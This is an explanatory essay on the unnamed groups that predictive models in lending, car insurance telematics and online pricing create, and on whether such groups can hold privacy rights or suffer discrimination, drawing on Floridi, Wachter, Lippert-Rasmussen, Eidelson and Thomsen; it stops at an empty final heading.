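# Protecting groups that AI models create and no one has named in advance

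## How models form groups that no one has named

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use predictive models to decide how to treat people. Such a model uses what an organisation has recorded about a person to estimate something the organisation cannot yet observe, such as whether the person will repay a loan or crash a car. People with similar records get similar estimates, and people with similar estimates usually get the same treatment, so the model sorts a population into groups. Some of these groups match categories that the law already names, such as women or members of an ethnic minority, but many have no name, and the people in them seldom know that they belong to them.

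Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether and how such people are wronged when a decision goes against them. Computer scientists have developed multicalibration, a guarantee that predictions are accurate on average across a very large class of groups, including groups that nobody has listed. This guarantee can help when a model is mistaken about a group, but an organisation can also treat a group badly based on a correct prediction.

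### From a record to a decision

A *feature* is one item of recorded data about a person that a model can use. Income and missed payments are obvious features for a lender, but almost anything an organisation stores can serve. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch insurers that charged more for car insurance to customers whose apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Presumably the companies had found in their past data that people at such addresses had more accidents. They did not need to know why, as long as the correlation held up.

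A *predictor* is a function that takes a person's features and estimates the probability of some outcome, such as default on a loan. To build one, a bank runs a learning algorithm on its records of past loans, which include each borrower's features and whether they repaid. The algorithm searches for combinations of features that go with default. The result may amount to a rule such as "people with these four characteristics have a 5% chance of not repaying", which the bank then applies to new applicants.

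The estimated chance of default affects an applicant only once the bank sets a threshold for refusing loans. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose estimate is above 8%. It bases that threshold on how much it loses from a default and earns from a good loan, and it can change it. If it lowers the threshold to 6%, some people who would have received a loan last month join the group it refuses, although nothing about them or their records has changed.

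The number of possible groups grows quickly as features are added, and no one names each group. A promoter who knows only whether each person on a mailing list attended two past festivals, P and Q, can divide the list into at most four groups: people who went to both, only P, only Q, or neither. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the maximum, so 20 features allow for more than a million groups and 30 for more than a billion.

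Modern predictors attach a weight to each feature and add up the results, without sorting people into categories. The literature on group privacy, the idea that a group may have a claim over information about itself, argues that they still form groups, for two reasons. First, a predictor can describe people only by the features it has, so it cannot distinguish between people with the same values on those features. Second, organisations calculate probabilities in order to act on them, and once they act, everyone who receives the action forms a group, whether or not the classification was accurate.

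As features accumulate, a combination of them becomes less likely to describe a group. With a billion possible combinations and a few million customers, most combinations fit one person or nobody. But the bank's decisions still group people. An applicant with two unpaid phone bills and an applicant who has just changed job and city may both have an estimated default risk of 9%, and the bank refuses them both, though they may have nothing else in common. Applicants are also linked in a way they cannot see, because when one borrower defaults and the bank updates its predictor, the estimate can rise for everyone with a similar record, including people who have not applied yet.

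### Unions, ethnic groups and market segments

Writers on group privacy sort groups by how people come to belong to them. People choose to join a *collective*, such as a trade union or a patients' advocacy organisation, because of a shared interest or background. They belong to an *ascriptive group*, such as an ethnic group or the patients with a particular disease, by inheritance or circumstance, and ordinarily cannot join or leave at will. A third party assembles an *ad hoc group* for its own purpose, from correlations in data. Market segments are the standard example. Another would be dog owners in Wales aged between 38 and 40 who exercise regularly, if a health insurer found it worthwhile to offer them a better rate.

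The example shows that such grouping can favour people as well as hurt them. Members of an ad hoc group are in no position to notice either effect, because they have usually never heard of one another, the membership shifts with each new batch of data, and the group may last only as long as the question it was formed to answer. A union, by contrast, has officers and meetings, and members of an ethnic minority generally know they belong to it and can compare how landlords or employers have treated them.

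In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, the legal scholar Wachter divides the legally unprotected groups that AI systems create or use by whether people can understand them. Some are understandable, such as dog owners, video gamers, gamblers, single parents and "sad teens". People could always have discriminated against dog owners, but an organisation may have a reason to start if a model finds that dog ownership predicts something valuable. If gaming turned out to correlate with low earnings, gamers might lose out on loans or never see certain job advertisements.

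Wachter calls other groups *incomprehensible*. Their defining features may mean nothing to an observer, such as individual pixels in a picture, mouse movements on a web page, or electronic signals. Or people may understand the features but not the rule that combines them. Wachter's example is a program that clusters social media users by how often they use various words. Anyone can understand a word count, but the boundaries between the clusters don't match any distinction people draw in ordinary life.

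Whether people can understand a group probably depends more on how the predictor combines its features than on the raw data. In a study of pricing and customer-profiling tools, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2025), imagined a visitor to a betting site who lingers on the homepage and moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The site then shows a pop-up of popular sporting events to keep the visitor there. This group is easy to describe as reluctant gamblers. But if the same cursor data were fed into a predictor with several hundred other inputs, it might produce a group that nobody could describe. A list of the inputs is therefore not enough to tell whether a group is intelligible.

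### Why a proxy is a different problem

A *proxy* is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected attribute such as race or sex because it correlates with it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe two versions of a case in which an electricity company studies customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. It finds that 5% of them disappear, leaving an average debt of €1,000. The company starts asking everyone with those characteristics for a €1,000 deposit, while their neighbours pay €100. In one version, 90% of the people with those characteristics have dark skin. The company may not know this, but European law still classes what it has done as indirect discrimination, which covers practices that look neutral but put people with a protected characteristic at a disadvantage.

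In the other version, the car, postcode and birth years are the same, but the people who match them have the same mix of ethnicity, age and sex as the whole country. They pay the same deposit for the same reason, but it does not disadvantage any protected group.

An investigator who suspects a proxy for race knows which attribute to check, and can compare deposits across racial groups even without understanding how the predictor works. With an ad hoc group, the investigator has no such attribute to start from and would have to find the group before asking how the company treats it. Wachter therefore sets proxies aside as no new challenge for discrimination law, although she stresses that proving the link to a protected attribute is hard even in ordinary cases.

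The two cases are harder to separate in practice. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call their unprotected group far-fetched and concede that the categories overlap, since a practice that costs poor people more will in many countries also cost people with certain skin colours more. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, argues that apparently neutral variables, such as the length of phone calls or how often people change address, work as indirect measures of class, migration status or disability. So a group that looks ad hoc may be a proxy for a characteristic like these, with a correlation that nobody has yet looked for.

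### Groups misjudged and groups acted on

The usual minimum standard for a predictor is *calibration*, which means that the outcome occurs for a share *v* of the people to whom the predictor gives probability *v*. Suppose a lender's predictor gives 200 applicants a 10% chance of default. If the lender makes all 200 loans and 20 borrowers default, the predictor is calibrated at 10%.

Now suppose that 100 of the 200 borrowers have changed address often. Four of these frequent movers default, as do 16 of the other 100.

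| Applicants scored at 10% | Number | Defaults expected | Defaults observed | Observed rate |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Frequent movers | 100 | 10 | 4 | 4% |
| Everyone else | 100 | 10 | 16 | 16% |
| All | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10% |

The total is still 20, so a check on all 200 shows no error. But the predictor gives the frequent movers a rate two and a half times their actual one. With a threshold of 8%, the lender would turn all 200 away, including the frequent movers, who would have got loans if their estimate had been accurate.

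The frequent movers are a *group the model misjudges*, meaning people whose outcomes differ on average from the probabilities the model gives them. The applicants refused because of their scores are a *group the model acts on*, meaning people who get the same treatment because the model scores them alike. The two groups can partly overlap. Some frequent movers might have scored 3% for other reasons and received their loans, and half of the 200 refused applicants are people whose risk the predictor had understated.

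A decision can also harm a group even when it involves no misjudgement. In the electricity company's case, we assume that the historical figure of 5% correctly forecasts how many of the group will fail to pay. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a customer, Alice, who has never missed a payment but must hand over €1,000 because she drives the wrong car in the wrong postcode. They class her complaint as one about incorrect predictions, but the prediction is correct in the sense of calibration, since 5% of the group do fail to pay. Alice can still object to how the company uses the prediction. The deposit is twenty times the expected loss of €50 per customer, though the company only holds that money. A predictor with more features might separate Alice from the customers who fail to pay, but better calculations with the current three features will not help her.

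### Night drivers and online shoppers

Car insurance is a recent example of grouping by behaviour. Many insurers offer telematics programmes, which use a phone app or a device in the car to record how a customer drives, and adjust the premium accordingly. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Telematics Survey Report* (2025) covers 16 insurers whose programmes are all fully automated. The programmes record speed and braking, but also time of day, altitude, idle time and how the driver handles the phone. *Insurance Companies Claim Telematics Will Save You Money on Auto Insurance* (DeLong, 2025) reports that insurers tend to charge more for driving at night.

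People who drive at night are an example of an ad hoc group. They have no common history, and some learn that they are in the group from their insurance bill. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service describes a driver, Farhan, whose insurer warned that it would cancel his policy unless his score improved. His score was low partly because he regularly drove at night for work, and he complained that no one had told him this would count. In the United States, the FTC alleged in January 2025 that General Motors had collected data on hard braking, speeding and late-night driving from its customers' cars and sold the data, without proper notice or consent, to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set rates and refuse cover.

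The FTC's final order, announced in January 2026, bars General Motors from disclosing such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires drivers' express consent to collect or share them for twenty years. The agency objected to the secrecy, not to the grouping. In its replies to public comments, the FTC (2026) pointed out that drivers may still send their data directly to their insurers in return for discounts.

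How much this costs people is only partly known. Among 263,703 enrolled Maryland policies in 2023, the telematics score raised the rate at renewal for 23.6%, lowered it for 31.16%, and left it unchanged for about 45%. The Maryland Insurance Administration warns that the unchanged share is too high because some customers who enrolled that year had not yet reached a renewal. Its count also omits people who cancelled or left during the year, so it would not include a driver in Farhan's position. The findings are not broken down by kind of driver, so they cannot show whether night drivers paid more. WSB-TV reported on a driver whose premium rose 80% after General Motors had shared 603 entries about her driving, but other factors also affect premiums, so this one case does not show how much of the increase was due to the data.

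Treatment also varies by insurer. DeLong lists five large insurers, including Allstate and Progressive, that raise premiums for a poor score, and five others, including State Farm and USAA, that say they use the score only to grant discounts. A driver could face a surcharge from one insurer and only miss a discount at another for the same habits.

There is less evidence about online prices. In the press release for an FTC staff study of pricing tools in January 2025, Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, said that retailers frequently use personal information, down to mouse movements, to set prices. But the study's use cases are hypothetical, and some of the companies that supplied documents denied that their tools set individual prices. In October the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to hand over detailed information about personalised pricing,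 so better evidence may come.

Even for night driving, the public evidence does not show which kind of problem this is. Shift workers on empty roads might crash less often than their scores imply, in which case insurers misjudge them and a finer predictor would lower their premiums. Or they might crash as often as predicted, and pay more because of the hours their employers set. The Maryland findings do not compare scores with later claims, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. The US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, in an investigation of telematics, raised the further possibility that people who drive to or from late shifts are disproportionately Black, Latino or on low incomes. If that is true of an insurer's own customers, the hour of a journey is at least partly a proxy for race.

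## Whether an ad hoc group can itself be harmed

When an insurer charges more for driving at night, each driver who pays the higher premium loses money. Philosophers disagree about whether the group of night drivers can also be harmed, beyond the losses of its members. If it can, building a profile of night drivers may be a wrong even if the insurer never uses it, and someone might be entitled to complain on the group's behalf. Otherwise, an insurer that never uses the profile has probably harmed no one.

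Most of this debate has used the term group privacy. Data protection law mainly covers information about identifiable people, so organisations often remove names before they analyse data. Linnet Taylor, in a chapter of *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017), argues that a group remains visible even when its members are anonymous. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, researchers used mobile phone records to trace people fleeing the capital, in order to target cholera prevention. A government could use similar records to follow migrants towards its border and decide whether to rescue them, without knowing who any of them were.

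During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, authorities fenced off a slum and posted guards, shutting healthy people in with infected ones. Taylor worries that coarse phone data, which show only the antenna nearest to each phone, would encourage more decisions like this. In *A Theory of Group Privacy*, Puri (2020) likewise argues that people can lose autonomy and control over their social identity while remaining anonymous. But the people who fall ill or drown in such cases are individuals. The examples show that anonymity protects a group's members poorly, which is consistent with the view that only members are ever harmed.

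### What a group would need

An *individualist* holds that harm to a group is always harm to its members. Edward Bloustein, who introduced the idea of group privacy in 1978, took this view. He defended a "right to huddle", the privacy that people seek when they associate with others, and thought it belonged to each person in the huddle (Helm, 2016, *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*). Anton Vedder, a philosopher who wrote about group profiles in 1999, was concerned that data mining would lead organisations to judge people by a group's characteristics instead of their own. Each person judged this way can also make that complaint individually.

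*A moderate interpretation of group privacy illustrated by cases from disaster management* (2020) argues that profiling by category justifies a right to group privacy only as a way of protecting the members' own privacy. Luciano Floridi, in his chapter of the volume by Taylor and colleagues, illustrates this moderate position by comparing most people to sardines. The net is meant for the shoal, so saving one sardine may require protecting the whole shoal, though the purpose is still to save the sardine.

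The opposing view is that some groups have moral standing of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* calls this the *corporate* conception, and a football club is one of its clearest examples. The club may benefit from dropping a player who badly wants to play, and it remains the same club after he leaves.

Supporters of this view disagree about what gives a group such standing. Peter French requires an organisation with rules, offices and a way of making decisions, which excludes people waiting at a bus stop or everyone on a middle income. Christian List and Philip Pettit require the group to be an agent that forms beliefs and aims and acts on them with some consistency. Dwight Newman holds that a group must keep its identity as members come and go, and have values and a structure that distinguish it from other groups. Others require members to feel bound to one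 another.

The drivers whom an insurer scores lower for driving at night fail nearly all of these tests. They have no officers or common purpose, and many don't know that the group exists. The best argument that the group itself can be harmed is that a group, like an infant, can be harmed without being able to act. But an infant has a welfare, and someone would still have to explain what the group's welfare is, apart from the welfare of each driver.

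A third account, the *collective* conception developed by the philosopher Joseph Raz, avoids this problem. On this account, people can jointly hold a right that none of them holds alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of pedestrians in a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safety is too small to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be enough. The pedestrians need to share this interest, but they don't need an organisation or a shared history. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that this approach treats stamp collectors and nations the same way.

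Night drivers could qualify in the same way. An insurer might not be obliged to pay for an audit because one driver wants to know whether the surcharge is justified, but it might be if 50,000 drivers want to know. The drivers would hold that claim jointly, although any harm would still be to individual drivers.

| Account | What a group needs | Trade union | Night drivers |
|--|--|--|--|
| Individualist | No group qualifies | Only members suffer harm | Only drivers suffer harm |
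| Corporate | A lasting identity and, depending on the author, organisation, agency or solidarity | Qualifies | Fail most versions |
| Collective | A shared interest strong enough to create a duty | Qualifies | May hold a joint claim, but only drivers suffer harm |

### Privacy as part of identity

The main argument that an ad hoc group has interests of its own relies on Floridi's account of privacy. He rejects two better-known accounts. In the first, privacy matters because it prevents bad consequences, such as distress or unfair treatment, but this would allow a society to abolish privacy if people were better off without it. In the second, personal information is property, but copying information does not take it away from its owner, and people can want privacy in a public street, where they own nothing.

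Floridi proposes instead that people are partly made up of the information about them. In his view, a person's information belongs to them as their memories do, not as their land does. He therefore compares a breach of privacy to kidnapping rather than trespass. He defends people's right not to have their identities changed in ways they do not know about or want. He calls this a right to "inviolate personality", a term he takes from an 1890 article by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis.

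Floridi believes that groups can have a right to privacy too, and uses a pile of books to show how. The pile is flammable because each book is flammable, but it can be too heavy to lift even though every book is light. Sometimes group privacy is like the pile's flammability, and is only the sum of the members' privacy. In other cases it is more like the pile's weight. His example is a private funeral. He finds it odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to one, and more natural to say that the mourners have that right as a group.

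On this account, there are two ways to breach someone's identity. An *active* breach copies or manipulates their information, as when a company turns a driver's journeys into a profile. A *passive* breach imposes new information on them without their consent. For example, a driver whose app repeatedly labels her a risk may begin to see herself as one.

Writers who apply the theory to ad hoc groups think that algorithms mostly cause passive breaches. They count a classification as a breach even if the person never learns of it, because it could still affect her identity later. This stretches the idea considerably, since a score that a driver never sees cannot put pressure on how she thinks of herself, although it can pass from one company to another and change how they treat her.

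### From shared data to a group interest

With this account of privacy in place, the argument for ad hoc groups has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The identity of a person or group consists of information about it.
2. Changing that information without consent wrongs the person or group, even if nothing bad follows.
3. An ad hoc group has an identity in this sense, made up of the rule that decides who belongs and the predictions about how members will behave.
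4. No single member owns this information, since it comes from many people's behaviour and applies to all of them.
5. A group can have interests that others ought to respect even if it cannot act and its members are unaware of it.
6. The group therefore has an interest in how others make and use its profile.

The fourth premise describes a real effect, since one borrower's default can change the bank's estimate for others. The profile is also not a sum of the members' identities, because it uses only a few of each person's features.

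But the fact that no member owns the profile does not show that the group does. No Londoner owns the city's average rent, and few people would think that Londoners as a group are wronged when someone calculates it. Anyone defending the first premise has to explain why a risk profile is different. A people's memories and customs plausibly make it what it is, but it is much less plausible that a rule on an insurer's server does the same for drivers who have never heard of the rule.

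Puri (2022), in *The group right to privacy*, defends a group right on the grounds that people's privacy is interlinked. On the collective conception, the way people's data affect one another could also support the more modest conclusion that drivers have a joint claim, even if no one shows that the group has an identity.

The fifth premise faces a similar difficulty. Since an ad hoc group cannot express a wish, supporters of the argument suggest using its members' individual wishes to infer what the group would want if they could meet. They maintain that the result is still the group's interest. But if the members' wishes are the only evidence for that interest, an individualist can reasonably ask what it adds to the interests of the members. The supporters present their conclusion as tentative and do not claim to have settled whether ad hoc groups can hold rights.

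### Why a correct profile can still be a breach

In this argument, a profile's accuracy is secondary. Suppose a lender corrects its overestimate of the risk of lending to frequent movers, and more of them get loans. The lender has still replaced one description they never agreed to with another, and on this theory they keep their interest in the description as long as it applies to them.

Supporters think a group would presumably want others to classify it accurately, so correcting the estimate does some good. But better predictions cannot answer the complaint that an outsider decided what kind of people the group's members are, and they may strengthen that complaint if they require more data.

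Critics reply that this would condemn much useful knowledge. The discovery that smoking causes cancer exposed every smoker to higher insurance premiums, including those who took no part in the research. If smokers had an absolute right to prevent such inferences, they could have blocked studies that later persuaded other people not to smoke. People also can't have a duty to avoid inferences they draw without meaning to, such as guessing from small signs that a friend has lost his job.

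Defenders of group privacy can answer that the right is not absolute in practice. They would weigh it against individual privacy and the social, commercial and scientific benefits of the analysis. Medical research would then usually go ahead, perhaps after consultation with patients. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the right alone decides few cases. Most will depend on the weighing, in which the effects on individual people will count heavily.

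### When the model changes

Ad hoc groups are also unstable. A union can lose members and survive because its rules and purposes continue. But when an insurer retrains its model, the rule that defined an ad hoc group may change. A model that last month grouped people who drive after midnight might now group people who drive after eleven and brake hard. It is hard to say whether this is the same group with a new profile or a different group.

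There are also far too many possible groups to protect them all. In another chapter of the volume by Taylor and colleagues, Kieron O'Hara and Dave Robertson conclude that protection is more manageable if it covers only groups that people know they belong to. That limit would exclude most ad hoc groups.

Floridi thinks it is a mistake to begin by listing groups, because a company starts with a purpose, then chooses the features that matter for it, and only then arrives at a group. Profiling therefore determines which group might have a complaint. He compares this to a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same grievance. In one American case about clothes dryers that could allegedly catch fire, the eligible group was people who had bought certain models between 2002 and 2011. Nobody had any reason to think of them as a group before the dispute.

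This works well for complaints about the past. A court or regulator could define a group as everyone a particular version of a model marked down between January and March, even if the model has since changed. It works less well for a continuing right to control a profile, because someone would have to decide which of the new model's groups had inherited that right.

### Members who cannot find one another

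The private funeral may be the best example of group privacy, but the mourners know one another. Critics of the argument for ad hoc groups therefore distinguish two kinds of group privacy. In the first, members share facts they keep from outsiders, as players do in a football huddle. In the second, which the critics call *inferential* privacy, outsiders cannot work out sensitive facts about people from the available data.

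The critics accept that a team or a family can have a right to keep its secrets. They deny that this supports a right for night drivers, who have no shared secret. The insurer knows more about the group than its members do. The critics argue that any limited right against intrusive inferences belongs to each driver.

Strangers who share a trait can become a real community. In Facebook's early days, users who listed a band among their interests could click on its name to see everyone else who had, and some of them might have formed a community. Night drivers might likewise find one another through a campaign about premiums. The critics would not then object to treating them as a group with its own interests. But the insurer would have set the premiums before the campaign began, so the new group would be complaining about something that happened to its members when they were still strangers.

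### Who would exercise the right

Philosophers also disagree about what rights are for. On the *choice theory*, a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, so a group that cannot make choices cannot hold one. On the *interest theory*, a right protects an important interest, even if its holder cannot exercise it. Supporters of rights for ad hoc groups therefore have to rely on the interest theory, and the group needs someone to act for it.

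A public authority or a recognised association could speak for an ad hoc group. The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero, whose work Helm reviews, compares data protection to consumer law, which protects the common interest of buyers who have no relationship with one another. He suggests that authorised third parties could represent people whom algorithms have grouped together. Helm notes that the damage is usually easier to see in consumer cases, which may be why the law has been slower to recognise a collective interest in data.

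A representative would also have to decide what the group wants. One careful night driver might want the insurer to collect more data, so that it could tell her apart from reckless ones. Another might want it to stop tracking journeys altogether. The drivers cannot settle this by a vote, as a union's members could, because they do not know about one another. A campaigner could easily present her own opinion as theirs.

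Supporters of group privacy have considered how much power the right should give. The strongest version would let the group or its representative control any processing that adds to the group's profile, while the weakest would only encourage companies to explain to people how their data affect them. A middle version would require companies to keep representatives informed and let them examine the processing, but not veto it. This version seems the most practical, since a veto would let one representative block a service that many members might like.

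### Remedies before and after the fact

There are two broad models for putting the right into practice. A *reactive* model involves looking for harmful classifications after a company has used them, then compensating people or correcting the system. It borrows from class actions and from the American law of *disparate impact*, which restricts practices that disproportionately affect protected groups, whatever the reason for them.

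Harm to an ad hoc group is hard to detect because the group has no protected attribute to guide the search. The cases people notice are likely to be spectacular failures, while small disadvantages that build up over years go unnoticed.

A *proactive* model would prevent certain profiles from being made. Lawmakers could prohibit some kinds of data, or forbid companies from using predictions for some purposes. This would help people who never discover that they belong to a group. But lawmakers would have to judge which groupings are harmful before anyone has seen them. A broad ban on location data could have prevented the work on cholera in Haiti.

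Asking each person for consent, as General Motors must now do, does not avoid the choice between these models. Drivers who agree to share their data help insurers learn what night driving predicts, and insurers can then apply what they learn to any other customer whose night driving they know about.

Supporters of group privacy concede that, if ad hoc groups cannot hold rights, the same protections could be based on their members' rights or on a duty of the organisations that process data. A duty has the practical advantage that a group such as night drivers would not need a spokesperson. An insurer could be required to search for groups that its scores disadvantage, even if no member had complained.

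## Whether disadvantaging an ad hoc group is discrimination

One reason to make insurers look for groups that their scores disadvantage is that the insurers may otherwise discriminate against those groups. Philosophers can use the word *discrimination* neutrally, for any worse treatment because of a trait, but in ordinary speech it is an accusation that requires the accused to justify what they did. Many philosophers reserve the word for worse treatment of groups with a particular place in society, such as women or religious minorities. By that definition, an insurer that overcharges night drivers may be careless or greedy, but it does not discriminate against them.

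### Four conditions

Much of this debate starts from a definition by Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark. Thomsen, in *Three lessons for and from algorithmic discrimination*, adapts it to automated decisions. On his version, an organisation discriminates against a group under three conditions:

1. It treats the group's members differently, in some respect such as employment, from how it treats or would treat other people.
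2. The difference puts them at a disadvantage in that respect.
3. Their membership of the group causes the difference in a suitable way.

Lippert-Rasmussen adds a fourth condition, that the group must be *socially salient*, meaning that membership in it shapes how people interact across many social settings.

Suppose an employer trains a screening program on old personnel files. People born on a Tuesday happen to have left their jobs sooner, so the program rejects applicants born on that day. The employer treats these applicants differently, since it hires people born on a Wednesday. It could answer the charge of discrimination if it had rejected everyone. The applicants are also disadvantaged in the relevant respect, which is employment with this company, even if one of them finds a better job the next week.

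The condition about causes is harder to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* distinguishes two readings of it. The first requires the trait to be among the discriminator's reasons, which is a problem here because nobody at the company has thought about Tuesdays. The second requires only that the trait explain the outcome, which here means that the applicant would have got the job had she been born a day later. Thomsen assumes that a program meets the condition if group membership is one of its inputs and affects its output, as it does under the Tuesday rule.

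Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination requires the group to be socially salient, so the company's rule is foolish but not discriminatory. Race, sex and religion affect how people fare with employers, landlords, universities and the police, while the weekday of someone's birth affects at most one employer's decisions.

He limits discrimination to salient groups because he wants the word to be a good, though fallible, sign that something wrong has happened. For the same reason, he requires the act to belong to a widespread pattern that makes it harmful or disrespectful. His definition covers both men and women, since sex is salient for both. Other philosophers limit discrimination to groups that are already badly off, which excludes men as well as ad hoc groups such as people born on a Tuesday.

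An ad hoc group might become salient. If employers, landlords and banks all bought the same score, and it was lower for people born on a Tuesday, the weekday of their birth would affect how others treated them in many parts of life. The definition does not clearly require anyone to know this. But people notice race and sex, the usual examples, in one another, and it is unclear whether a pattern that only a computer detects would make a group salient.

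### Eidelson's challenge

The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson rejects the salience requirement. He imagines an employer who hires people by hair colour in a society where hair colour has no wider importance. It seems natural to say that this employer discriminates, but a definition that requires salience would not count the practice as discrimination. Eidelson requires only that the discriminator respond to some perceived difference between the victim and other people.

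Eidelson also objects to how philosophers arrive at such restrictions. They tend to exclude a case from the definition because it seems harmless to them, which builds a moral judgement into the meaning of the word without anyone having to defend it. He would first define discrimination and then ask separately when it is wrong.

Thomsen makes a similar point in a draft paper, *But some groups are more equal than others* (2011). He asks why firing someone for having a three-syllable first name should be less serious, other things being equal, than firing her for being Muslim. He argues that ordinary usage does not settle the matter, since few people would be puzzled if a man whose boss disliked names beginning with F said he had suffered discrimination. Anyone who limits the word to certain groups therefore needs a moral reason, and Thomsen finds no convincing one. Without such a reason, the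 limit arbitrarily denies some people a protection that others enjoy.

If Eidelson and Thomsen are right, any ad hoc group can suffer discrimination, even people born on a Tuesday. But calling something discrimination would then do much less to show that it is wrong. Andrew Altman, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, argues that Eidelson's account is too broad. A thief who robs one house because the neighbours have better locks has also responded to a difference between people, but that is not what makes theft wrong. Defenders of salience think the concept is useful because it picks out injustices that have historically been especially widespread and serious. They consider the hair-colour employer a marginal case that should not decide what the word means.

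Eidelson's version has its own difficulty with algorithms because it still requires a *perceived* difference. A manager who hires by hair colour perceives one, but if a program combines several hundred inputs, perhaps nobody at the company knows what distinguishes the people it rejects. Saying that the program perceives the difference on the company's behalf would stretch the meaning of "perceive".

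Dropping the requirement that a group be socially salient also does little to protect ad hoc groups from indirect discrimination, as when a minimum height for firefighters excludes more women than men. On the prevailing view, such a rule discriminates indirectly only if the disadvantage can be traced to past direct discrimination against the same group, and an ad hoc group has no such history. A rival view requires the group to be among the worst off, whatever the cause, but the members of an ad hoc group may be rich or poor.

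So the definition of discrimination doesn't settle whether disadvantaging an ad hoc group is wrong. On Eidelson's view, someone still has to show that rejecting people born on a Tuesday is wrong, and Wachter notes that Eidelson leaves this open even for hair colour. On Lippert-Rasmussen's view, the rejection could be wrong even though it wouldn't count as discrimination.

### A lender that refuses slow scrollers

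The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes* mentions "people who scroll slowly" as a group without social salience. Suppose an online lender records how applicants move through its form. Its model estimates that slow scrollers have a 10% chance of default, and the lender refuses everyone above 8%. It therefore refuses Ruth, a slow scroller who has repaid two earlier loans in full.

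We also assume that slow scrolling does not correlate with age, disability or any other protected attribute. This is generous to the lender, because people with poor eyesight or a tremor probably do scroll more slowly. If they do, scroll speed is partly a proxy for a protected attribute, and the case is more familiar. Under this assumption, the only question left is whether the lender wrongs Ruth by refusing her for scrolling slowly.

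### Harm

On a *harm-based* account, discrimination is wrong because it leaves people worse off. The harm is a reason against the act, although other reasons can outweigh it. If Ruth ends up without a loan, or with a more expensive one, the lender has harmed her. If another lender offers her the same terms that afternoon, the harm is small because she has lost only an hour.

A defender of this account could call losing the first loan a harm in itself, whatever happens later. But all discrimination would then be wrong by definition, because disadvantage is already part of the definition of discrimination. The philosopher Shu Ishida avoids this result by counting only a loss to the person's life as a whole as a harm.

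Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson give more weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. They are also concerned with how many small acts together keep a group disadvantaged. No one has done this to slow scrollers, so only the first concern could apply, and it depends on Ruth's own position. Refusing her is worse if she is poor, but the same is true of a poor applicant whom the lender refuses for any other reason.

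Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, uses harm to explain what is bad about automated decisions that disadvantage a group. He compares this account with three common tests of fairness, which require a program to give two groups the same rate of favourable decisions, the same rate of correct decisions, or the same balance between the two possible kinds of error. He objects that an organisation can pass such tests by *levelling down*, or making things worse for the group that is doing better. For example, the lender could equalise its refusal rates by turning away fast scrollers as well, but Ruth would still have no loan.

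Thomsen also considers cases in which someone will be harmed whatever the program does, so a new rule seems only to shift the harm from one group to another. He replies that the total harm can still change, because the same decision hurts some people more than others. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, gives the example of a low credit rating for changing address often, which may do far more damage to someone with little income or education than to a well-paid professional.

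Thomsen developed his account for indirect discrimination, whereas the lender uses scroll speed itself. But a refusal harms Ruth equally whether the discrimination is direct or indirect, and he does not limit his analysis to particular groups. His account therefore covers slow scrollers without anyone having to show that they are a social group. It also makes their group almost irrelevant, since Ruth has much the same complaint as anyone else who needed a loan and did not get one.

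The usual objection to harm-based accounts is that discrimination can be wrong even when it harms no one. Suppose a sexist employer fires a woman and convincingly blames her performance. She soon finds a better-paid job and never learns the real reason, and the firing doesn't affect other women. Most people still think he wronged her. The objection has much less force for slow scrollers. If Ruth gets an equally good loan elsewhere and never learns why the first lender refused her, it is hard to see what complaint she has. Harm may therefore explain more of what matters about disadvantaging an ad hoc group than about disadvantaging women.

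### Disrespect

Other philosophers would say the sexist employer acts wrongly because he disrespects the woman he fires. In Larry Alexander's early version of this account, the disrespect consists in a false belief that some people have less moral worth than others. The lender has no such belief about slow scrollers, so on this version it does nothing wrong.

Eidelson's version divides respect into two parts and does not depend on beliefs about worth. One part is giving a person's interests the same weight as anyone else's, which a doctor fails to do if she turns patients away because of their race. The other is treating people as *autonomous*, as people who shape their lives through their own choices. A fire department that rejects every woman without testing her strength fails to do this, because it ignores what each applicant may have done to become strong.

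The lender can say that it weighs everyone's interests equally and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is too high. Its defence on autonomy is weaker, because Ruth chose to repay two loans and the lender turned her down for how she scrolled. Her complaint is weaker if the predictor took her repayments into account and her scrolling only decided a close case, but the lender should be able to show this.

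The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau has argued that careless treatment can be disrespectful too. Someone who adopts a rule without considering whether it unjustifiably disadvantages others does not treat their interests as equal to her own. A lender that never checked whether slow scrollers default more often would be careless in this way. A lender that checked, found the estimate correct and considered the cost to applicants would have a good answer to this objection, even though Ruth would be no better off.

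On this account, the verdict depends entirely on how someone made the decision, and with a large predictor it may be hard to find that person. If staff chose scroll speed as an input, they are responsible for that choice. If they fed in everything the website recorded and never looked at the result, nobody made any decision about slow scrollers, respectful or not. One can criticise the staff only for using the program without examining it, and that fault is the same whichever groups the program disadvantages.

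Some philosophers also doubt that a person's reasons can make an act wrong. Saving a drowning man in the hope of a reward is permissible, though the rescuer deserves less credit for it. By the same reasoning, the lender's carelessness might make the lender blameworthy without making the refusal wrong.

### Demeaning treatment

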